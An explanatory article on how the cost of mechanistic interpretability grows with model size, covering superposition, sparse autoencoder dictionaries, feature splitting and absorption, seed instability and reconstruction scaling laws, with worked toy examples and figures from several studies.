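# The cost of interpreting larger AI models: dictionary size, compute and analyst labor

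## What has to be interpreted, and who or what does the work?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody writes down the rules that the trained network follows. Those rules are implicit in the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover these rules. Researchers examine the intermediate numbers that a model computes, split them into parts that a person can name, and trace how those parts lead to the output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach supports stronger claims about a model than testing its behavior does, but takes more of researchers' time and more compute. They also warn that it can scale poorly to large models.

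### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then passes each token through a stack of layers, and at every layer it computes a list of numbers for that token, called an activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which the layers share one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the stream to a communication channel and give its width as hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

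A layer consists of attention heads, which move information from one token's stream to another's, and a feed-forward block, usually called the MLP, which works on each token separately. The hidden units of the MLP are called neurons. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream carries the combined output of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

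Researchers interpret a target model (the model under study) by looking for features, which are the concepts or properties it represents, such as the color red or an error in a line of code. They usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. In language models, few neurons seem to match one feature cleanly, and many respond to several unrelated ones, which makes interpretation harder. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a model may represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. This explanation is called the superposition hypothesis.

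A small example from Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, shows how that can work and when it fails. Suppose a network has two dimensions in which to store colors. If red takes the direction (1, 0) and blue takes (0, 1), no room remains for green. Three directions spread evenly around a circle make room for all three colors:

- red: (1, 0)
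- green: (−0.50, 0.87)
- blue: (−0.50, −0.87)

Any mixture is now a weighted sum of these vectors. Mixtures can become ambiguous when all three colors are present at once. A dark red, with one third red and no green or blue, lands on the point (0.33, 0). A salmon with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue lands on the same point, because the green and blue parts cancel each other vertically and cancel most of the red horizontally. Nobody could tell the two apart from the activation alone. If at most two colors ever occur together, every point has only one reading, but this excludes salmon and white, which need all three.

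The three directions above are far from perpendicular because two dimensions leave little room. The number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so large spaces can hold many more. Each active feature still looks like a faint activation of the others, so the scheme depends on few features being active at a time. Ivanitskiy and colleagues calculated how few for a simplified network with d dimensions and n features whose directions are well spread. If the active features are drawn at random, the network can identify them with high probability as long as their number stays on the order of d/log n. A guarantee that covers every possible combination holds only up to about the square root of d, or roughly 100 active features in a stream of 10,000 dimensions.

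Superposition remains a hypothesis in real language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with several meanings can arise without it, and that the standard tools for finding features can return interpretable results even where no superposition exists. This uncertainty makes it hard to estimate how much work interpretation will take. The number of features, unlike the number of neurons, is unknown, and the width of the residual stream sets no useful upper limit on it.

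### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

The main tool for separating features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network trained on the activations of the target model. An encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z in which almost all entries are zero. A decoder then approximates x from the few nonzero entries. Each entry in z is a latent with its own learned direction, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. The dictionary size, n, is the total number of latents. Many papers also call the latents "features", but a latent is something the SAE has learned and may or may not match anything that the target model uses.

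In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed at OpenAI, the whole device fits in three lines:

- encoder: z = TopK(E(x − b))
- decoder: x̂ = Dz + b
- loss: ‖x − x̂‖²

Here E and D are matrices of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Training adjusts E, D and b to reduce this loss and uses no predefined list of concepts. The sparsity, k, is the maximum number of latents that can be active on one token. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), from Anthropic, used an older design that keeps every positive entry and adds a penalty on their total size to the loss. In that design, the number of active latents, often written L0, results from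 training and varies from token to token.

The three colors can serve as a toy dictionary, with b set to zero and k to 1. The activation (−0.30, 0.87), for example, is full green plus a fifth of red. The encoder scores each latent by how far the activation points in its direction.

| Latent | Direction | Encoder score | Kept by TopK | Contribution to the rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
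| Red | (1, 0) | −0.30 | 0 | none |
| Green | (−0.50, 0.87) | 0.90 | 0.90 | (−0.45, 0.78) |
| Blue | (−0.50, −0.87) | −0.60 | 0 | none |

The rebuilt activation is (−0.45, 0.78), which misses the original by (0.15, 0.09). The squared length of the miss is 0.03 and that of the original is 0.84, so about 3.6% of the activation is lost. The unexplained variance is the same ratio over many tokens, with the average squared error divided by the error from always guessing the mean activation (zero in this example). Two active latents could rebuild the original exactly, as one part green plus 0.2 parts red. More active latents make the reconstruction more accurate but the description longer, and as k approaches the width of the stream, rebuilding the activation becomes trivial and uninformative.

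If the training text had never involved blue, the blue latent would never have activated. Gao et al. and Templeton et al. both count a latent as dead when it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens. Dead latents take up memory and compute without representing anything.

Real dictionaries are much bigger. The largest that Templeton and colleagues trained, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, had about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active per token, and these explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Roughly 65% of the latents were dead, which left about 12 million in use. Some of that waste was due to the training method. Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder differently and added a training term that reactivates dead latents, which reduced the dead share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4.

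### Building, tracing and reading

Interpreting a model this way involves three costs, which recur at different times and need not grow together.

Building the dictionary takes one training run per model and layer. For a given stream width, the compute grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps. The 34 million latents above cover one layer of one model.

Researchers have to trace a model's computation separately for each prompt. A dictionary lists parts without showing which of them produced a particular answer, so researchers have to follow the influence from part to part. One way is to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents affected other latents and the output on one prompt. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods of this kind explain the choice of one token. An answer several pages long contains thousands of tokens.

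After a dictionary is trained, someone has to interpret its latents, which are directions without labels. An analyst looks at the passages that activate a latent most strongly, proposes a description, and checks whether the description holds on other text and whether changing the latent changes the model's output as expected. Even at a hasty one minute each, the 12 million working latents in the Sonnet dictionary would take one person 200,000 hours, or about a hundred working years. Templeton and colleagues gave part of the checking to another AI model, Claude 3 Opus, which rated how well passages matched a proposed description. Interpreting neurons directly would avoid the training run but not the labor. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that a reasonably complete account of one behavior still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

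### Chinchilla, 2023: a large model read by hand

Labor was a concern before anyone had trained dictionaries of this size. Early work on circuits, the sets of components that jointly produce one behavior, dealt with very small models, either two-layer transformers or the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (July 2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the same methods on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They picked a skill that only the large model had, naming the letter of the right answer on MMLU, a test of four-option multiple-choice questions. The 70-billion-parameter model was right 68% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family was right 26% of the time, about what guessing gives.

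The researchers studied only how Chinchilla gets from the text of an answer it has already settled on to the letter A, B, C or D. They did not study how it knows which answer is true, and they used only six MMLU topics at which the model was particularly good.

Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP, for a total of 5,200 components. Because the residual stream is a sum, the team could calculate how much each component added directly to the score of the correct letter, averaged over 128 prompts. Just 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, supplied 80% of the positive contributions. The team tested this finding with activation patching. When they replaced the activations of those 45 components on one question with activations recorded on another question that had a different correct letter, the output usually switched.

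The researchers then sorted the heads by eye, according to which tokens each one drew on. The most interesting group, the "correct letter" heads, draws on the label of the right option and raises that letter's score. Heads in earlier layers carry information from the text of the correct option to the end of the prompt, where the correct letter heads use it. What the correct letter heads match on is simple in one respect, since the team could compress it to three dimensions without hurting performance on the test questions.

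The meaning of the three dimensions was harder to determine, and the team found only part of it. If the dimensions encoded just "the nth item in a list", the choice of labels should hardly matter. But when the team replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. Position in the list therefore explains part of what the dimensions encode, but nobody could say what explains the rest. The two components with the largest direct contributions also had a much smaller effect when patched, and the team could not fully explain why. They treated each MLP as a single block without examining its neurons, and they did not find most of the circuit's earlier stages.

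The study gives mixed evidence about scale. The calculations used on small models also worked on a 70-billion-parameter one, with a good deal of engineering but no new ideas. The human part was slow. Lieberum and colleagues described manual work of this kind as "very labor intensive" and called for automating it, and Nanda, in a forum post also titled *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, called the project "a many month manual slog". This doesn't prove that the model's size made the work slow. Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, guessed that such mechanisms are messy in models of every size, and no one ran the same study on a smaller model for comparison (the smaller Chinchillas lacked the skill). The case does show that months of expert work produced a partial account of the last step of one narrow task. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) later examined labels other than A to D, and two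 and a half years after the Chinchilla paper, in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), researchers were still working out how models tie an answer to its letter.

Suppose developers build a model a hundred times larger. An interpretation cost that grew with the square root of model size would rise tenfold, and interpretation would become cheap relative to the model. A cost that grew in proportion to size would rise a hundredfold and keep its share of the budget. A cost that grew as the 1.5th power of size would rise a thousandfold, and after a few more such increases in model size no developer could pay it. The three costs of building, tracing and reading may well grow at different rates, in which case the fastest-growing one would eventually account for most of the total.

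## How many dictionary entries does a larger model need?

The largest Sonnet dictionary had about 12 million latents in use, but that number alone does not show how much of the model's knowledge they cover. To measure this, Anthropic's researchers started with concepts that were clearly part of that knowledge and looked for corresponding latents.

### Which concepts get a latent of their own

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the same layer of Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recorded the five latents that activated most strongly on the last token. Sonnet then wrote a description of each latent, and a human rater judged whether any description singled out the concept. The standard was strict enough that a latent for mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman would fail,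 while one for mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman, would just pass.

Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary.

They then ran a more systematic test on chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts whose names are single words with one common meaning, and estimated how often each occurs by searching for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The count is imperfect for words like "lead", which have other meanings. Common concepts almost always had a latent and rare ones usually had none. The frequency that separated the two groups was similar in all four categories, and it fell as the dictionary grew. In each dictionary, a concept had a better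 than even chance of having its own latent once its frequency exceeded a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of latents that were not dead.

| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Live latents | One divided by the live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

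When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. If the pattern continues, capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents. With 65% of latents dead, that would mean almost 3 billion in total. The SAE would also need proportionally more training data, assuming that learning a concept takes a fixed number of examples.

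Templeton and colleagues suggest that the rule may be connected to Zipf's law. In many collections, the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one, so the millionth is ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. If concepts follow this pattern and an SAE learns them in order of frequency, the rarest concept learned with n live latents has rank n and a frequency proportional to 1/n. Reaching concepts ten times rarer then takes ten times as many live latents. Fewer would be needed if frequency fell faster than Zipf's law predicts. If it were proportional to 1/n^1.5, for example, about 4.6 times as many would be enough.

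A concept without its own latent may still appear in the reconstruction, because several latents can express it together. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A smaller dictionary might therefore still represent the missing boroughs, but an analyst looking for one would have to know which combination of latents to search for.

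The experiment also leaves open whether a concept is harder to find because it is rare in the SAE's training data or because it is rare in Sonnet's. The SAEs were trained on text very similar to Sonnet's training text, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. If rarity in the SAE's data is the cause, researchers could find a rare concept with few extra resources by training the SAE on text that mentions it often. This would help less if the target model represents the concept only faintly because it was rare in the model's data.

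The rule does not include the target model's size, which matters only through the concepts the model has learned. If a larger model retains facts that are ten times rarer in its training text, a dictionary would have to be about ten times larger to give each of them a latent. Templeton and colleagues tested a single model, whose size Anthropic has not disclosed, so their results cannot show how fast the required dictionary size grows as models get larger.

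### Estimates of the total

Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Sonnet contains, but thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding them all. About two weeks later, OpenAI announced its dictionary of 16 million latents in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), and suggested that a full map of a frontier model might take "billions or trillions of features". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. He compared this with the more than 30 million features found in Sonnet, a figure that seems to include the dead latents. Neither OpenAI nor Amodei showed a calculation, so their numbers are best read as informed guesses.

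Under the frequency rule, a dictionary with a billion live latents, about 80 times as many as the largest Sonnet dictionary had, would cover concepts that occur about once in a billion tokens. A trillion latents is harder to make sense of, because a once-in-a-trillion concept would appear only about ten times in a training set of ten trillion tokens, which gives a model little to learn from. If a model does need a trillion latents, many of them probably represent something other than rare names, such as fine distinctions of context.

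Geometry does not narrow the range much. *Representational Capacity* (2026) calculates that Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, has room for about 40 million nearly perpendicular directions. That is well below a billion, but it depends on how much the directions are allowed to overlap. The paper takes this tolerance from the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens, and hypothesizes that it also applies to features. The 40 million is also an upper limit, and the model may use far fewer directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a looser limit. In theory, a model can fit exponentially many features and read them out, if few are active at once.

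### Are the extra latents new?

All of these estimates treat one latent as one concept. But a larger dictionary also uses some of its latents to divide familiar concepts into more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in the smallest Sonnet dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, each more specific. The total number of live latents also grew about elevenfold from the smallest dictionary to the largest, so if every concept had split this way, the largest would have had no room for new concepts. But the two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart nearby in the smallest one.

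*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAE stitching, a method for telling the two kinds of growth apart. It adds a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and the reconstruction now counts it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so as a shortcut the researchers compared latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They treated a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2).

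An earlier forum post by Bussmann and Leask, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives counts for two very small GPT-2 dictionaries, with 768 and 1,536 latents. By the 0.7 threshold, 657 latents in the larger dictionary were novel, including one that activates on the phrase "make sure". Of the 657, 628 reduced the error when added individually, and adding all of them reduced it by almost 10%. The other 879 latents resembled ones in the smaller dictionary, and 598 of those increased the error when added. Since the larger dictionary had only 768 more latents, most of the growth at this scale seems to have gone into new information.

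Dictionaries spanning a wider range of sizes showed more redundancy. Bussmann and Leask took seven dictionaries with nearly 98,000 latents in total and kept only the latents that were sufficiently different from those already chosen, which left about 40,000. After some retraining, this combined dictionary had a lower reconstruction error than an ordinary one with 98,304 latents. However, the comparison is biased in its favor because it used many more active latents per token, which by itself reduces the error.

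Some latents in larger dictionaries are combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with shapes that can be red, green or blue, and circular, square or triangular. Six latents can describe every object, one for each color and one for each shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for every combination, such as "blue square", and then needs only one active latent per object. SAE training rewards using fewer active latents, so it favors the nine-latent dictionary. With three properties of ten values each, a dictionary needs 30 latents to represent each value separately, but 1,000 to represent every combination. A dictionary could therefore keep growing without representing any additional property.

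To see whether this happens in a real model, the researchers trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the latent directions of another SAE, in this case a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The meta-SAE had only 2,304 entries, with about four active at a time, but it explained 55% of the variance in the 49,152 directions. Its entries also resembled the latents of ordinary small SAEs. To test whether the breakdowns made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and had it pick the right latent out of five. It succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

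The meta-SAE missed 45% of the variance, so many latents could still be more than combinations. Splitting can also be useful. In GPT-2, a single weekday latent in the smallest dictionary became separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in a larger one, and an analyst may well want those. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size yields a complete list of basic features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. They studied only two language models and no dictionaries as large as Sonnet's. A reader of the earlier post pointed out that a dictionary of any size can split some features too finely while still missing others that are too rare.

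### How general latents develop gaps

When a feature splits, the pieces are usually easy to recognize. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, had separate latents for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". An analyst who wants both can combine them. The paper also describes a problem that is harder to notice, called feature absorption.

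The word "short" has two features, the word itself and the property of starting with S. An SAE could have a latent for each and activate both whenever the word appears. It can also activate just one, by adding the "starts with S" direction to the latent for "short" and leaving the general S latent inactive on that word. Training favors this second option because the reconstruction is just as accurate and uses fewer active latents. The general latent still looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it doesn't activate on "short", and its description doesn't mention that exception.

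Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with artificial data that contained four known features in perpendicular directions. An SAE with four latents recovered all four features perfectly when they occurred independently. The researchers then changed the data so that one feature occurred only together with another, more common one. The latent for the common feature stopped activating whenever the rarer feature was present, and the latent for the rarer feature pointed in the combined direction of both. Because the dictionary had one latent for each feature, a lack of capacity could not have caused the absorption.

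The researchers compared latents in Gemma with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labeled activations. One latent detected words starting with S fairly well, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it failed to activate on "short". A latent specific to that word activated instead. This latent pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main latent did, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent, that latent no longer had a significant effect on how the model identified the word's first letter.

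They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. Growing the dictionary can therefore make its general latents less reliable even as it adds latents for rare concepts. Monitoring a broad property such as deception would require the general latent and an unknown number of specific latents that had absorbed parts of it.

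### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If a dictionary listed the features a model really uses, training the dictionary twice should produce roughly the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They matched the latents of the two dictionaries one to one and counted a latent as shared if it and its match had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

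For Pythia 160M, a small research model, the two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents shared only 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared 30%. The share of latents with a match rose slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents were meaningful. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well, but the closest latent in another dictionary was unrelated. A single training run can therefore miss interpretable latents that another run would find.

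If researchers retrained the Llama dictionary with a new seed, about 70% of the new latents would have no close counterpart among the old ones and would need new labels.

The overlap also fell as Paulo and Belrose made the dictionary larger, which suggests that larger dictionaries are further from any common list. Part of the fall may be due to too little training, since they generally used the same number of tokens at every size and larger dictionaries need more data. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found that agreement between seeds depends heavily on training. With a stricter similarity threshold of 0.9, about 20% of latents in dictionaries of 16,384 matched after 200 million training activations, but almost none matched when the SAEs trained repeatedly on just 12,288 activations. A low match rate may therefore reflect insufficient training as well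 as real ambiguity in the model.

More training does not entirely remove the disagreement. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on a middle layer of GPT-2. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning that a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, meaning that a similar one appeared in at most 5%. In longer runs, the unstable share leveled off at around 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than the agreement Paulo and Belrose found, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions and allowed several latents to match the same one.

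Removing the unstable latents had a much smaller effect on both the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity. Descriptions of unstable latents more often referred to fragments of words, while those of stable latents more often referred to phrases and broader meanings. The unstable latents were not random, since they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, as if each SAE had divided that region differently. The researchers showed with artificial data that this can happen when many features share a few dimensions, though they do not claim that it explains every unstable latent in GPT-2.

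Pooling latents from several runs and keeping the ones that recurred most often produced a more reproducible dictionary with almost no loss of accuracy, but this requires several training runs for each layer. The researchers also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Stable latents largely disappeared, but AI-written descriptions of the latents could still score highly. High-scoring descriptions are therefore weak evidence that a latent corresponds to something the model has learned.

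### When latents pile up on one curved feature

A dictionary could also grow for a long time without finding many new features if it uses the added latents to represent common features more finely. Some features seem to vary continuously in several dimensions. The days of the week in GPT-2, for example, lie roughly around a circle. An SAE can approximate such a curved feature, called a feature manifold, with a few latents or cover it more finely with many. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modeled how an SAE would divide its latents between refining common features and discovering rare ones.

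Their model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features do not interfere with each other. Absorption violates the first assumption and superposition the second, but together they make the problem simple enough to solve. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the share of tokens on which feature i is active, m<sub>i</sub> the number of latents assigned to it, and L<sub>i</sub>(m<sub>i</sub>) the loss that remains on that feature. With n latents in total, the SAE has to minimize

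p₁L₁(m₁) + p₂L₂(m₂) + …, where m₁ + m₂ + … = n.

In the simplest case, every feature is either on or off and one latent captures it fully. A second latent for the same feature would add nothing, so the best dictionary of n latents gives one to each of the n most common features. A dictionary twice as large then captures twice as many features. The frequency rule seems to describe this case.

For a curved feature, extra latents can keep reducing the loss. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle, SAEs with more latents divided the circle into shorter arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. Suppose a curved feature occurs with frequency p, and the loss on it falls as m<sup>−β</sup>, where m is the number of latents representing it and a small β means slow but persistent improvement. Adding one more latent to this feature reduces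 the total loss by about βp/m<sup>1+β</sup>, while using that latent to represent a new simple feature with frequency q reduces it by about q. The SAE therefore does best by adding latents to the curved feature until βp/m<sup>1+β</sup> drops below q.

If the curved feature is active on a tenth of all tokens and β is 0.05, it receives about 3,300 latents before a feature active on one token in a million gets its first, and about 2.4 million before a feature active on one token in a billion does. With β equal to 1, these numbers drop to about 320 and 10,000, because the loss falls much faster and additional latents soon reduce it very little.

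The overall outcome depends on how β compares with α, which measures how quickly features become rarer. Michaud and colleagues assume that the ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i<sup>1+α</sup>, and that the loss on every feature falls with the same β.

- If α is smaller than β, the number of discovered features grows in proportion to n.
- If β is smaller than α, it grows only as n<sup>(1+β)/(1+α)</sup>. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, ten times as many latents find about five times as many features.

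A single curved feature can take up most of a dictionary. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, α was 0.5 and β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented just 3 million features, because the other 97 million latents all went to the curved one.

Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows the true values of α and β. From how often latents activate in dictionaries for Gemma 2, they suggested that α is between 0.5 and 0.7. That estimate is doubtful because the frequencies they measured fell roughly as rank to the power of −0.6 to −0.7, which would make α negative under their own definition. They also note that absorption and splitting can distort these frequencies.

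The evidence on β is somewhat reassuring. When the researchers trained SAEs on points on the surface of a sphere with six to eight dimensions, the SAEs improved very slowly, with β around 0.05, and could use at least 10,000 latents. But every point in those tests was equally far from the center, as if the feature were always equally strong. When the researchers let the strength vary, which they consider more realistic, the SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. They think this is probably the strongest argument against a pile-up in practice.

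They also looked for direct signs that thousands of latents covered the same curved feature. If so, many latents should point in almost the same direction, but few in the Gemma dictionaries did. Some of these dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a nearly identical neighbor, but in the one dictionary the researchers examined more closely, all of those neighbors were dead. A vision model had many more near-duplicates, which may have been redundant copies.

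The coverage tests on Sonnet cannot show whether latents pile up on a few common features, because the mathematical model predicts a similar frequency rule in both cases. The frequency at which a feature gets its first latent falls as 1/n<sup>1+x</sup>, where x is the smaller of α and β. The observed threshold of about 1/n suggests only that x is close to zero. A billion live latents might therefore be enough to find a once-in-a-billion concept even if latents do pile up, but most of them would be fine subdivisions of those common features, and someone would have to sort through them.

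## How quickly does a larger dictionary reduce the error?

A larger dictionary usually reconstructs activations more accurately, whatever mix of new, split and redundant latents it contains. This improvement is easier to measure than the number of features found, because researchers can compute the unexplained variance of any SAE. They train many dictionaries and fit a curve to the errors to get a scaling law, an equation that predicts the error from the dictionary's size, its sparsity or the compute used to train it. These equations are usually power laws, in which each tenfold increase in size reduces the removable part of the error by the same percentage.

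### Error for a budget, error for a size

Gao and colleagues measured the error of their GPT-4 dictionaries in two ways. One fixes a compute budget and looks for the lowest error that any dictionary can reach within it, even if training has not finished. Developers of language models use the same approach to plan their training runs. If C is the compute as a fraction of what OpenAI spent on pretraining GPT-4, the fitted curve is

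L = 0.09 + 0.056 C<sup>−0.084</sup>,

where L is the unexplained variance. A budget of one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute gives an error of about 0.24.

The other way is to fix the dictionary size and train until the error stops falling, a point called convergence. This gives the best reconstruction the training method can achieve at that size, however much compute that takes.

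Gao and colleagues call the first approach "arguably unprincipled" for dictionaries. People train a language model to lower its prediction error, but they train an SAE for its latents and use the reconstruction mainly as a check. Comparing errors across sizes is also unfair, because some of a larger dictionary's advantage comes from having more ways to describe an activation, whether or not its latents are more meaningful. With 32 active latents, the choice of which ones are active can carry about 410 bits of information in a dictionary of 100,000 latents and about 650 bits in one of 16 million. Training to convergence doesn't remove this advantage, but it shows what each size can achieve. In practice, Gao and colleagues would stop somewhere between the two.

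Which design looks better can depend on whether they are compared by compute or by dictionary size. A Switch SAE divides its dictionary into groups called experts and saves compute by using only one group for each activation. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that on GPT-2, a Switch SAE often matched the error of an ordinary SAE with about a tenth of the compute. But it did worse at the same dictionary size, possibly because several experts had to learn copies of the same feature.

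### The law for GPT-4

For dictionaries trained to convergence, Gao and colleagues fitted one equation that covers both the dictionary size n and the number of active latents k:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β<sub>k</sub> ln k + β<sub>n</sub> ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

The first term is the reducible error, which shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second is the floor, which does not depend on n. The floor may reflect parts of the activations that have little structure for a dictionary to learn.

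| Constant | Fitted value | Role |
|---|---|---|
| α | −0.50 | sets the overall level of the reducible error |
| β<sub>k</sub> | 0.26 | adjusts that level for the number of active latents |
| β<sub>n</sub> | −0.017 | gives the small part of the size effect that does not depend on k |
| γ | −0.042 | makes dictionary size matter more when more latents are active |
| ζ | −1.32 | sets the overall level of the floor |
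| η | −0.085 | lowers the floor as more latents are active |

In practice, a higher k (more active latents) reduces the error. The positive β<sub>k</sub> alone would increase it, but γ outweighs β<sub>k</sub> in any dictionary with more than about 500 latents.

For a fixed k, the equation becomes much simpler. With k = 32, ln k is about 3.47, and the three pieces are:

- exponent on n: −0.017 − 0.042 × 3.47 = −0.163
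- multiplier: exp(−0.50 + 0.26 × 3.47) = 1.49
- floor: exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 3.47) = 0.20

The law is then L = 1.49 n<sup>−0.163</sup> + 0.20. For 100,000 latents, the first term is 0.23, so the total error is 0.43. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes and sparsities.

| Active latents (k) | Error at 100,000 latents | At 16 million | At 1 billion | Floor | Growth in n that halves the reducible error |
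|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | about 70 times |
| 128 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.18 | about 23 times |
| 512 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | about 12 times |

With 32 active latents, making the dictionary 160 times larger, from 100,000 to 16 million latents, lowers the unexplained variance from 43% to 30%. Making it about 60 times larger again, to a billion latents, would lower the unexplained variance by only 5 more percentage points, to 25%, most of which would be the floor.

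Activating more latents on each token reduces the error more than enlarging the dictionary does. With a dictionary of 100,000 latents, going from 32 to 128 active ones reduces the error about as much as making the dictionary 16 times larger would, but an analyst then has four times as many latents to read on every token.

The values for 16 million and a billion latents are extrapolations. Gao and colleagues plot the joint law for dictionaries of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 latents, so a billion is about 10,000 times the largest of these. OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million latents but lacked the compute to reach convergence, so its error is an imperfect test of the prediction.

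### Why the extrapolation is uncertain

The two GPT-4 laws give different floors for the error, 0.09 in the compute law and 0.16 to 0.20 in the joint law at the sparsities in the table. Nobody can observe either floor, because reaching it would take a dictionary of unlimited size or an unlimited budget.

In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained 96 SAEs on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with 16,000 to 128,000 latents and an average of 32 active per token. Their fitted law has a floor of 0.24 and an exponent of 0.486 for dictionary size. This means that a dictionary about four times larger halves the error that comes from its limited size, compared with about 70 times for GPT-4.

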